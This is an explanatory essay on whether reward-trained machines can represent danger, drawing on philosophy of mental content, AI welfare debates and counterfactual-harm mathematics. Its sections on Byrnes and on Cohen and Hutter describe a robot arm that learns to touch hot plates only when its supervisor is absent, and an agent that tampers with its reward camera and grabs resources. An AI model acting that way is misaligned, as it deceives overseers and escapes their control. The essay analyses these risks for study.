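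The content of the command also matters. When Charles disconnected the wire that gave him shocks, he obeyed "less of this experience" but not "less of this damage to my hand". A program that could switch off its own penalties would be in a similar position. If Barlassina and Hayward are right, human pain also commands us to get rid of the pain, not the damage, and people avoid injury partly because that is often the best way to avoid pain.

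If evaluativism is right, the program's learned value of −8.75 for the hotplate might represent touching the plate as bad. Carruthers holds that in animals, valence represents what is bad for the animal's own evolutionary success. On that account, even a parent's horror at her child's burn would represent harm to her own chances of passing on her genes, rather than harm to the child. So even in people, unpleasantness alone might not pass the test of representing whose harm it is. It would also fail the specificity test, since Carruthers treats unpleasantness as a common scale on which people can compare a burn with an insult. People can tell the two apart because they also have sensations and beliefs, which suggests looking for a machine's grasp of danger in what else it has learned as well as in its penalties.

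The kitchen program has no evolutionary success to protect. A designer chose its penalty, perhaps to keep a child from copying the arm, to protect the arm, or only to make a game harder. The learned value would be −8.75 in every case. Whether that value represents touching the plate as bad for the child, for the arm or only for the score depends on what gives a trained state its content, and on whether the designer's purpose helps determine that content.

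## Philosophical arguments about whether reward can teach a machine what danger is

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Many philosophers think mental states get their content in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on functions, which defenders of these theories usually trace to natural selection or a similar process. If learning from reward is similar enough to natural selection, training could give a program's internal states content, and the history of that training would help determine whether they represent harm to a child, damage to a robot arm or only a low score.

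### How training can give a state a function

Fred Dretske developed a theory of this kind in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it used to occur when red pellets were there, so on Dretske's theory it represents red pellets.

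The same thing could happen in a robot arm that has a camera and a neural network:

1. Before training, one unit in the network happens to be active mostly when a hot surface is in view.
2. The arm touches many surfaces. It usually receives a penalty if the unit is active, and usually receives none if it isn't.
3. The training rule strengthens the connection between the unit and the movement that pulls the arm back.
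4. From then on, the unit's activity makes the arm pull back, and it has this effect because it used to accompany hot surfaces.

On Dretske's theory, the unit now has the function of indicating hot surfaces. If it becomes active at a cold plate painted orange, it fails to perform that function and misrepresents the plate as hot. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains that Dretske distinguishes a behaviour's triggering cause from its structuring cause. Here the triggering cause is the unit's activity at that moment. The structuring cause is the past link between that activity and heat, which explains why the unit controls the arm.

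Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback, like natural selection, as a source of functions. According to Butlin, Shea's reason is that both processes build complex systems that reliably bring about the same outcome in varied conditions. A robot arm that avoids hot surfaces in dim light and from unfamiliar angles is such a system. Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. A gas hose may keep leaking because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function, and the leak is not a complex system of the kind Shea describes.

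A state that represents heat does not yet represent danger. But suppose another unit came to control the arm because it responded to hotplates, bare wires and blades. These things look and feel different, and their main similarity is that they can injure someone. On Dretske's theory, that unit would be a good candidate for representing danger.

### Whether a reward-trained system has goals

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by receiving the correct label after each guess. Some pattern of activity inside it came to produce the label "panda" because that pattern occurred in response to pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, and Dretske would have to call it an agent, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

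Butlin argues that, unlike AlexNet, a reinforcement learning system changes the situation it faces next by acting, and learns to choose actions for what they lead to over a whole sequence. He concludes that such systems have goals. The simplest kitchen program would probably not qualify, because touching the plate ends the episode and the program only has to learn which option earns the most reward. The version that first rolls through a doorway would qualify, because it has to learn a sequence of actions. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, a later paper, argues that systems that use a model to search ahead can even act for reasons, in a sense.

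Butlin sets representation aside and identifies greater reward as the standard of success for these systems. A robotic arm that burns a child but receives no penalty has not failed by that standard. His argument therefore supports the claim that a reward-trained machine can have goals, but it does not show that any of those goals concerns harm.

A learner's concerns may also show in how it divides up situations, separately from the rewards it assigns to them. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that this shows Masha still holds some of her old values, even though she rejects them on reflection. A program that divides kitchen situations only by whether the hot plate is on cannot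 take account of a child. If it learns to divide them by whether a child can reach the plate, it has picked out something that matters to danger, whatever reward it then assigns to each situation.

### Language models and human feedback

Language models learn mostly from text, which raises an older doubt about whether their words mean anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of either person. But the octopus has never encountered a coconut or a tree, so its replies about them seem to have no meaning of their own. A language model that produces the sentence "The stove is hot" may be in the same position.

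Mollo and Millière reject this conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), arguing that a state is about something in the world if it has the right causal and historical relations to that thing. The causal relation can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because what they have heard comes ultimately from people who have. A language model is connected to burns in a similar way, because people who had burned themselves wrote some of the text it learned from.

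The historical relation is harder to find, because predicting the next word is a task about text. Mollo and Millière find it in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, usually with truthfulness as one criterion. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and a training rule adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. According to Mollo and Millière, this gives the language model the function of producing true statements, so that it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. The model can have this function without performing it well. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does them less harm than a missed predator, but they still represent predators.

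If this is right, a model could represent the fact that bleach and ammonia together give off a poisonous gas. It would have learned this by being judged on truthfulness, which depends on facts about chemistry and lungs as well as on text. Mollo and Millière rely mainly on this criterion. Raters also rank answers for harmlessness, but that supports the argument less, because a model could learn to refuse to give bomb-making instructions by recognising what raters disapprove of, without representing anyone's injuries. Mollo and Millière also stress that a state can have meaning without understanding or consciousness, as when cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them.

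The rankings are a weak point in this argument. A rater rewards what seems true to her, so she rewards a falsehood if it convinces her. The model's history therefore fits at least as well with the function of producing statements that raters believe as with the function of producing true ones.

### One history, several contents

Philosophers have long discussed this difficulty using the example of a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. The signal from its eye might represent a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. Most such things in the ponds where frogs evolved were flies and therefore food, so natural selection would have favoured the same frogs whichever of these the signal represented.

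Ruth Millikan determines what the frog's signal represents by asking what has to be true for the frog's response to serve its function. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so on her view the signal represents food. Karen Neander asks what the detector responds to, and concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. If a frog snaps at a pellet it cannot digest, it has made a mistake on Millikan's view, but on Neander's it has correctly detected a small, dark, moving thing.

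On Millikan's approach, if reward does for the robot arm what survival did for the frog, the arm's state represents a coming penalty rather than danger. During training, pulling back helped only when a touch would have brought a penalty. But Millikan also allows that artefacts get functions from their makers, so if the designer chose the penalty to protect children, the state might represent danger to children. The program is the same whatever the designer's purpose, so no experiment on the program alone could show which of the two the state represents.

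Buckner shows that Dretske faces a similar problem. Suppose the unit in the robot arm was active on 100 occasions during training. The surface was hot on 92 of them and glowed orange on 97, and touching it brought a penalty on 90. Dretske at first required a perfect match between a state and what it indicates, so the unit would represent none of these things. He later allowed a looser match, so the unit could represent any of them. The closest match is the orange glow, which is not dangerous in itself. Buckner adds that requiring a perfect match rules out mistakes during training, which real learners make all the time.

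### Hazard or getting caught

A machine's training can also fit a content that concerns the person who gives the penalties. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI systems that might learn as the brain does, argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that a penalty for stealing looks the same to the learner as a penalty for getting caught stealing. Suppose the robot arm saves time by reaching across the hotplate and touching it, and a supervisor gives it −10 whenever she sees it touch a hot plate. Two different rules would then lead to the following behaviour:

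| Plate | Supervisor | Penalty for touching | An arm that avoids hot plates | An arm that avoids getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Watching | −10 | Stays away | Stays away |
| Hot | Absent | 0 | Stays away | Touches |
| Cold | Watching | 0 | Touches | Touches |
| Cold | Absent | 0 | Touches | Touches |

If the supervisor never leaves, the rewards fit both rules equally well. If she sometimes leaves, they favour the arm that avoids getting caught, because it saves time while she is away and is not penalised for it. Byrnes's point is stronger than the point about the frog because imperfect supervision can actively teach the wrong rule.

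Byrnes doubts that it would help for the supervisor to set traps by pretending to leave. He compares the learner to a prisoner who has failed to escape several times. The prisoner has learned which attempts don't work, but he still wants to escape, and he will leave if the guards vanish and the gate is open. Byrnes also argues against the hope that a learner will prefer "avoid hot plates" because it is the simpler rule. A program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, he argues, so it could surely learn an exception for unsupervised plates.

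Byrnes admits that his argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the highest-reward strategy. The argument also concerns what the arm avoids more than what it represents. In the table, even the arm that avoids getting caught has to tell hot plates from cold ones, because the supervisor penalises it only for touching hot ones. An arm could therefore represent the hazard accurately and use that representation only when the supervisor is watching.

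In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives a related example of a hazard that is out of sight. Suppose a learner receives a penalty whenever it sees a large spider. At first it may also avoid places where it has reason to think a spider is hiding. But no penalty comes while the spider is hidden, so the learner gradually stops avoiding those places. It can also end the penalty by closing its eyes. People do not usually feel better about a spider after closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks this is because the brain's reward system responds to the belief that a spider is nearby as well as to the sight of one.

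An engineer could try to copy this by penalising a machine whenever it believes that someone is in danger. The machine would then have a reason to act even when no supervisor could see the danger. But the machine must already be able to form that belief before the belief can trigger the penalty, so it must have learned to do so in some other way. A reader of Byrnes's earlier essay also objected that a machine might learn to evade an internal signal as it evades a supervisor, and Byrnes partly agreed.

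### Aiming at the reward itself

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter reach a related conclusion without relying on an absent supervisor. In an article in The Conversation, they imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and an advanced agent receives the camera's reading as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read, so the agent has two hypotheses about what produces reward.

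The agent can test these hypotheses by placing a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper. Cohen and Hutter argue that from then on, the agent will try to control what the camera sees and ignore how good the world is. They expect a sufficiently powerful agent to take ever more energy and resources to protect the camera, leaving none for people. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent can interfere with its own feedback, that it plans rationally, and that it does not start with a strong bias toward one hypothesis.

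Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that even reward may be too specific a description of what a trained system aims at. Reward is a plausible aim because it is simple and the system can pursue it directly, without unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. Various other aims share these features, so training may not single out reward.

If Cohen and Hutter are right, their agent represents the world, because it has to distinguish the box from the camera to carry out the test. An agent in a kitchen would similarly have to distinguish a burn from the −10 that follows it, but it might represent burns accurately and still be indifferent to them. Their argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that a reward-trained machine would avoid danger for its own sake, but not that it could represent danger.

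### Varied training and causal models

An engineer can rule out some interpretations of what the arm's state represents by varying the training, for example by penalising the arm for touching hot plates that do not glow, rewarding it for touching harmless orange ones, or changing who supervises. But no variation in the rewards can rule out the interpretation "this will bring a penalty", because a state with that content would be correct in every training situation.

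More varied training may even favour systems that reason about how to get reward. *Physics of RL* studies this possibility in a mathematical toy model, where more diverse training makes such reasoning more likely, and enough diversity makes it dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start. This is plausibly because working out what earns reward helps in every environment, while a specific habit, such as avoiding glowing plates in one kitchen, does not. A toy model cannot show that real systems behave this way, but the result is a reason not to assume that variety alone will teach a machine about harm.

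A more promising reply appeals to causal models, which store what causes what. A learner might record that heat causes burns and, as a separate link, that burns cause the supervisor to give a penalty. It can then break either link alone. The model predicts a burn without a penalty if the learner disconnects the supervisor's button, and neither if the learner puts a glove on the child. A learner that stored only the value of touching the plate could not make these different predictions. The piece of paper in Cohen and Hutter's example is the same kind of experiment, so an agent that might be led by it to pursue reward could also learn from it that reward and harm are different.

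Buckner's theory suggests a way to tell which of these things a state represents. On his view, a state's content depends on what the system gets better at tracking when its predictions fail. Suppose the arm pulls back from the cold plate that someone painted orange. If it then measures the plate's temperature, finds its prediction was wrong, and adjusts the state to track heat more closely, the state represents heat. If it adjusts the state only when the reward differs from its prediction, the state represents reward. A researcher could check this by giving the system errors of each kind and seeing which change the state.

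On this account, a program that learns only from reward errors would represent only reward. But many systems also learn to predict what they will see or read next, and those predictions can fail because of what heat does to skin. Such a system would learn about danger from its prediction errors, though reward might still determine how it used what it had learned.

### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx questions an assumption behind much of this discussion, that reward is what a learner is trying to get. In a standard reinforcement learner, reward both updates the values and defines success. De Font-Reaulx argues that in people and animals, reward updates values but does not define success. He holds that a reward signal is evidence about what he calls basic value, which is what the mind is trying to get. Signals from the eye update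 our sense of how far away an object is, but that sense is about the object, not the signals. Similarly, the sting of a burn might be evidence that touching the plate was bad, without being what made it bad.

Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses equally likely, that touching the hotplate has a basic value of −10 and that it has a basic value of 0. A penalty signal follows 90% of touches if touching is bad and 10% if it isn't. After one penalty, the probability that touching is bad rises to

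(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The learner's estimate of the basic value is now 0.9 × (−10) = −9. If it then detects that the sensor was broken and would have sent a penalty regardless, the signal no longer counts as evidence. The probability returns to 0.5 and the estimate to −5, without another touch. The original kitchen program could not use this information.

This learner also has no reason to tamper with its own penalties. Disconnecting the sensor would remove the evidence without making the plate any less bad, just as Charles's hand was still in danger after he disconnected the wire that gave him shocks. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it works. He cites a precedent by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot treats a person's behaviour as evidence about what that person wants.

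The proposal is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument, because their agent goes wrong for lack of strong convictions about what reward measures, and de Font-Reaulx's learner has such a conviction built in. The calculation's 90% and 10% figures connect the signal with something beyond it, and the learner did not get them from the penalty. A machine would have to get them from a designer or learn them from another source. De Font-Reaulx notes that if the signals are systematically misleading, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food, the learner's estimates will not settle on the right answer.

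Basic value is also a single quantity. A burn and a lost token could have the same basic value, so a learner that estimated it perfectly might still fail to distinguish them. De Font-Reaulx does not claim that basic value has to correspond to anything in the world. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness, and argues that we could explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing is holy. Treating reward as evidence therefore gives a machine something beyond the signal to be right or wrong about, but does not by itself make that thing harm.

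### Having nothing to lose

Some philosophers raise a more basic objection, that nothing is good or bad for a machine. John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, agrees that minds have to care how things are going, but thinks reinforcement learning explains how they care. On her account, a mind assesses situations as better or worse with respect to its goals, which can range from survival to getting coffee. She thinks engineers can build many of these features into machines.

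Hans Jonas would have required more than this, since he argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that a machine exists whether it is running or idle, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps itself going and so always has something to lose. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo added that an organism must also be able to detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act to stay within them. The kitchen program doesn't keep itself going, and it doesn't detect or respond to threats to its survival. A reward of −10 changes a stored number without affecting how well the program runs.

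The hotplate can melt the arm itself, and ISO/IEC's definition of harm includes damage to property, so in an engineer's sense the hotplate is a hazard to the arm. Jonas could reply that the melting is bad for the arm's owner, not for the arm. A torpedo, for example, steers itself towards a ship and explodes on arrival, but nobody thinks the explosion is bad for the torpedo.

Shea's theory offers another response. As Butlin explains, Shea holds that functions can come from learning from feedback as well as from contributing to an organism's survival. If learning is enough, a state can have content even in a system with no life to preserve. Jonas and Di Paolo may be right that nothing can go well or badly for such a system, but its states could still have content.

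### Machines with needs of their own

Engineers could also make a machine's ability to function depend on what it does. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that keep themselves in working order, with bodies made of soft materials that can tear and sensors throughout. Man, Damasio and a colleague later built a neural network whose ability to learn rose or fell depending on the images it classified. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the meanings of the labels changed.

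Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed, gives a mathematical form to the idea of need. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature within a healthy range. Each quantity has a set point, and the learner's drive measures how far the body is from its set points. Reward is the reduction in drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

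Suppose the set point for a robot's fingertip is 30°C, drive is the number of degrees from that point, and reward is the reduction in drive. Touching a warm plate heats the fingertip by 40 degrees. If the fingertip starts at 30°C, it ends at 70°C, and the reward is 0 − 40 = −40. If it starts at −10°C because the robot has been working in a freezer, the same touch brings it to 30°C, and the reward is 40 − 0 = +40. Keramati and Gutkin showed that, under certain conditions, a learner that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time.

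The penalty in this design comes closer to representing harm because it depends on the body's condition and not just on a designer's list of forbidden actions. But if the thermometer jams at 30°C, the drive stays at 0 while the fingertip melts. A designer could also choose a set point of 200°C, and the robot would then destroy its own finger to reach it. Man and Damasio's proposal partly avoids this set-point problem, because a robot that damaged its own parts would stop working. Di Paolo might still object that the robot, unlike an organism, doesn't produce and maintain its own body.

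The set points also belong only to the robot. If a child touches the plate, none of the robot's temperatures changes, so the reward is 0. A designer could add the child's skin temperature to the equation, but the robot's response would then depend on the child's need, not on its own vulnerability. Having something at stake may therefore help a machine represent danger to itself without helping it represent danger to anyone else.

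### Danger to others

Danger is always danger to someone or something, but whoever represents it need not be the one at risk. A flight controller with plenty of air can see that an astronaut is running out of oxygen. If nothing could harm a machine, it could not accurately represent itself as in danger, but it might still be able to represent a hotplate as dangerous to a child.

A follower of Jonas could reply that the controller understands the astronaut's danger only because she too needs to breathe. On this view, a creature that had never needed anything would have no idea what it is for things to go badly. People may first come to understand harm through their own needs, but they also extend that understanding to harms that could never happen to them, as when a vet recognises that chocolate will poison a dog. Mollo and Millière's point about uranium applies here too. If a concept can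 pass from people who have had contact with something to those who have not, a machine with nothing at stake might get the concept of harm from the writing of people who have experienced it.

This reply depends on the claim that a trained language model's states are about the world. If that claim is wrong, the model has inherited only the word "harm" and not the concept. Those who argue that a machine with nothing at stake cannot have the concept therefore need to show that having it requires vulnerability, and not only that humans acquired it by being vulnerable.

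### Moral status

If a machine can have needs or goals, it may have moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, and people may owe it something. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Brian Tomasik argues that even simple present-day reinforcement learners deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral concern. His reasons are that sentience comes in degrees, that artificial reinforcement learning resembles learning in animal brains, and that this kind of learning is relevant to how well an animal's life is going.

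His best evidence for the resemblance is that brief bursts of dopamine follow the same prediction error that trains a program. But he acknowledges that learning is not the same as pleasure. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts food, the dopamine burst comes at the cue, whereas the pleasure comes mainly from eating. He suggests that pleasure might correspond to the reward itself when the animal is conscious of it. This leaves open whether a program is conscious of anything.

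Tomasik considers the objection that we notice no consciousness in the many subsystems of the human brain that are at least as complex as a simple program. He replies that these subsystems may be conscious without our noticing, because they do not affect what we remember or report. He points to patients who moan or scream under the sedative midazolam and later remember nothing. The example shows that pain can occur without a later memory or report, but not that it occurs in something as simple as a reinforcement learner.

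He also quotes a definition of pain as an unpleasant sensory experience that is caused by actual or potential injury and leads to protective reactions and learned avoidance. A program can meet the avoidance condition, but the injury condition is harder to meet because the kitchen program receives −10 whether or not anything has been damaged. The definition also requires an experience, and whether the program has one is a separate question.

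A penalty may not be suffering, because the designer's choice of zero point determines which rewards are negative. Suppose a program makes a fixed number of choices, and each time it gets −10 for touching the plate and 0 for leaving it alone. If the designer adds 20 to every reward, it gets 10 for touching and 20 for leaving, and the best behavior stays the same. If a negative reward were pain, this change would end all the program's pain. Tomasik could answer that a reward is painful when it is worse than the program expected. But then a learner that correctly predicted every penalty would never suffer, which seems wrong for animals, since a shock still hurts a rat that expects it.

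It may also be unclear who would be suffering. Tomasik himself asks which parts of a program are the agent and which are its environment. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that engineers who want to build AI agents will have to design or train them to be capable of consistency and unity of purpose. A system with many representations but no such unity might not have a single point of view from which things could go well or badly.

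More recent debate about AI welfare has focused on language models, and more on consciousness and agency than on penalties. In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which fits well with Jonas's argument. Tomasik had already rejected views that tie consciousness to biology, because he thinks they leave the main puzzle about consciousness unexplained. Also in 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, and called research on AI welfare premature. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, was more cautious. That year it let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, while saying that it was highly uncertain about their moral status. It also treats the question as open in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026.

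These positions affect how engineers should try to teach machines about danger. A robot that can tear, runs out of power and works to keep itself intact has a stronger claim to moral concern than a program that has learned from human writing that hotplates burn children. If both can represent the danger to a child, an engineer whose only goal is to keep children safe has a reason to build the program, since it has nothing of its own to protect.

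## Mathematical results on reward and harm

An engineer who wants a machine to keep a child safe might start by assigning a penalty to anything that could hurt the child. Some limits on what that penalty can express apply to any machine that receives it, and mathematicians can prove these limits without building a machine.

### Rewards without a fixed zero

Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged not only when a program makes a fixed number of choices, but also when a task never ends, such as running a robot arm around the clock. In such a task the program usually discounts later rewards, multiplying each one by γ (gamma), a number below 1, for every step of delay. If the designer adds c to every reward, every value rises by

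c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Let γ be 0.9, and let the arm receive −1 for each step in which it touches the hotplate and 0 for every other step. Touching the plate forever has a value of −10, and never touching it has a value of 0. If the designer adds 10 to every reward, −1 and 0 become 9 and 10, and every value rises by 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Touching the plate forever now has a value of 90, and never touching it has a value of 100. The gap is still 10, so the arm should still avoid the plate, although it no longer receives any negative rewards.

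The shift can still affect how the arm learns. Suppose both of its estimates start at 0 and it always takes the action with the higher estimate. If its first touch earns a reward of −1, it switches to the other action. A reward of 9 makes touching look better than the action it has not tried, so it may keep touching. An arm that tries both actions often enough will learn the same policy from either set of rewards.

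Adding a constant to every reward can change the best behaviour if the arm's actions determine when an episode ends. Suppose the arm loses 1 point per step until it puts a pan away, which ends the episode. Finishing in one step is worth −1 and never finishing is worth −10, so the arm should finish. If the designer adds 10 to every reward, finishing is worth 9 and never finishing is worth 90, so the arm should hold on to the pan forever. This happens because the program receives nothing for the steps after the episode ends. If the designer also gave a reward of 10 for each of those steps, finishing would be worth 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 99, which is again 9 more than never finishing.

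A reward therefore does not represent harm just because it is negative. In a task without an end, the designer chooses the zero point arbitrarily. In a task that can end, the program receives zero after the episode is over, so a reward of −1 is worse than stopping, but that may have nothing to do with anyone's health.

### The reward hypothesis

Many researchers assume the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses this hypothesis and the conditions it requires. It cites a proof by Bowling and colleagues that a reward based on the current situation and action can capture someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth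 concerns timing.

One axiom, completeness, requires a person to rank any two outcomes or judge them equally good. Abel and colleagues doubt that people can always compare, for instance, a walk on the beach with a breakfast, or happiness with justice. A designer who gives −10 for a burn and −1 for a broken cup treats ten broken cups as equal to one burn, even if she didn't mean to. Some engineers avoid this by scoring injuries separately and training the system to keep that score below a limit.

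Another axiom, independence, conflicts with choices many people make. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of gambles is the first with every chance divided by four, so nobody who maximises expected utility could make both choices. Regret is one explanation. Someone who gambles on the $4,000 and gets nothing knows she gave up a certain $3,000, so how bad the result is for her depends on what she would have had otherwise. On the most common account, harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

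### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned that account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. A system that compares only recovery rates cannot distinguish the two, but Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

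The difference can be calculated with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determines what would happen to each patient under each option. In the model, half of the patients are robust and will recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. These three traits are independent of one another.

- Under treatment 1, a patient dies only if she is not robust and is resistant, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. None of these patients would have recovered untreated, so the harm is 0.
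- Under treatment 2, a patient dies if she is allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. Half of the allergic patients are robust and would have recovered untreated, so the harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

For every 100 patients, the model gives:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

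The general definition uses a utility, U, which measures how well things turn out for the person affected. It compares the actual outcome with the outcome of a default action, which here is giving no treatment:

harm = max(0, U under the default action − U under the actual action)

Only losses count, because the formula takes the larger of the difference and 0. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Nobody can be sure what would have happened to a particular patient, so the full definition averages over the possibilities that the causal model allows, given what did happen. Predicting the harm of an action in advance also requires averaging over its possible outcomes.

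Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain from an action over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. If utility U is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, both treatments gain 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. A system that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for equal extra benefit. A designer can make it averse to harm by subtracting λ (lambda) times the harm from the utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but treatment 2 drops to 0.7.

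Risk aversion is not a substitute for harm aversion. In another example from the paper, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, add a guaranteed $10 to its return, or cancel it and give her $80. A risk-averse assistant might score each option by its average return minus 0.005 times its variance. Leaving the investment alone then scores 100 − 50 = 50, adding the $10 scores 110 − 50 = 60, and cancelling scores 80. The assistant therefore cancels, because its score penalizes the market's variance as if the assistant had caused it. An assistant with enough aversion to harm instead adds the $10, which leaves Alice better off than leaving the investment alone, however the market moves.

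### Objectives based only on outcomes

A designer could fix the hospital example by penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such fix works in every environment. Their Theorem 4 applies to any factual objective, meaning a score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome that actually occurred. Ordinary rewards are factual objectives, and so are the scores a model learns from human feedback.

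The theorem assumes that there are a default action and at least two others, and that for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better for the person affected than the worst outcome of the other. Under these assumptions, for any factual objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the objective can cause needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average, with less expected harm. Retraining the system after the change does not help if its objective stays the same.

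The proof relies on the fact that two environments can have identical outcome rates but differ in who is harmed. Suppose a doctor must prescribe drug A or drug B. Half of the patients would recover untreated, and 80% recover with either drug.

| Environment | Patients who die after taking A | Harm from A | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would all have died untreated | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Would all have recovered untreated | 0.2 | 0.1 |

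Each drug has the same outcome rates in both environments, so a factual objective gives it the same score in both. An objective that favours drug A therefore causes needless harm in environment 2, and one that favours drug B causes needless harm in environment 1. If the two drugs score equally, the objective does not prevent the more harmful choice.

The doctor in this example cannot choose to prescribe nothing, and the published proof also restricts the available options. Without that restriction, an objective that always favoured the default would be an exception to the theorem, since the default cannot be harmful compared with itself. Such an objective would also leave every patient untreated. The theorem also guarantees only that a troublesome change exists, and that change might be very unlikely in practice.

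The example also creates a difficulty for the proposed remedy. An objective that subtracts harm never leads to needless harm if the system has the right causal model. But a trial that measures only recovery cannot distinguish environment 1 from environment 2, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Richens and colleagues suggest that a system without a full causal model could assume the greatest harm consistent with the data. That maximum is the share of patients who recover untreated or the share who die when treated, whichever is smaller. It is 0.2 for both treatments 1 and 2, so this precaution would fail to distinguish them, as the definition was meant to do.

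### A lower dose with less harm

Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model from an analysis of several randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. Harm here means that a patient improves less than she would have with no drug, so it excludes side effects.

The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose somewhat below that reduced expected harm by about 90% and the improvement by only about 2%.

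The 90% figure is less impressive in absolute terms. With the model's published parameters, the formula gives an expected harm at 19.3 mg of only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. The calculation also assumes how the same patient would respond at different doses, which the trials did not measure. It shows that a harm-averse objective can lead to a different recommended dose, but it is not evidence that patients are currently taking too much.

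### Choosing what to compare with

The default action has a large effect on the result. If we keep the same causal model of the two treatments but change the default, the expected harm becomes:

| Default action | Harm from treatment 1 | Harm from treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.16 | 0 |

In a hospital where treatment 2 was standard, treatment 1 would therefore count as the harmful one, because some patients who die after receiving it would have survived with treatment 2. Richens and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. In their view, we can't say whether a treatment is harmful, just as we can't say whether it is effective, without specifying the alternative.

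The same flexibility is used to deal with omissions. Batman does no harm by keeping his golf clubs, because keeping them is the default. A shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for does cause harm, because the default is that he hands them over. Both answers seem right, but the formula gives them only after someone has set the defaults, which requires knowing that the clerk owed the customer the clubs.

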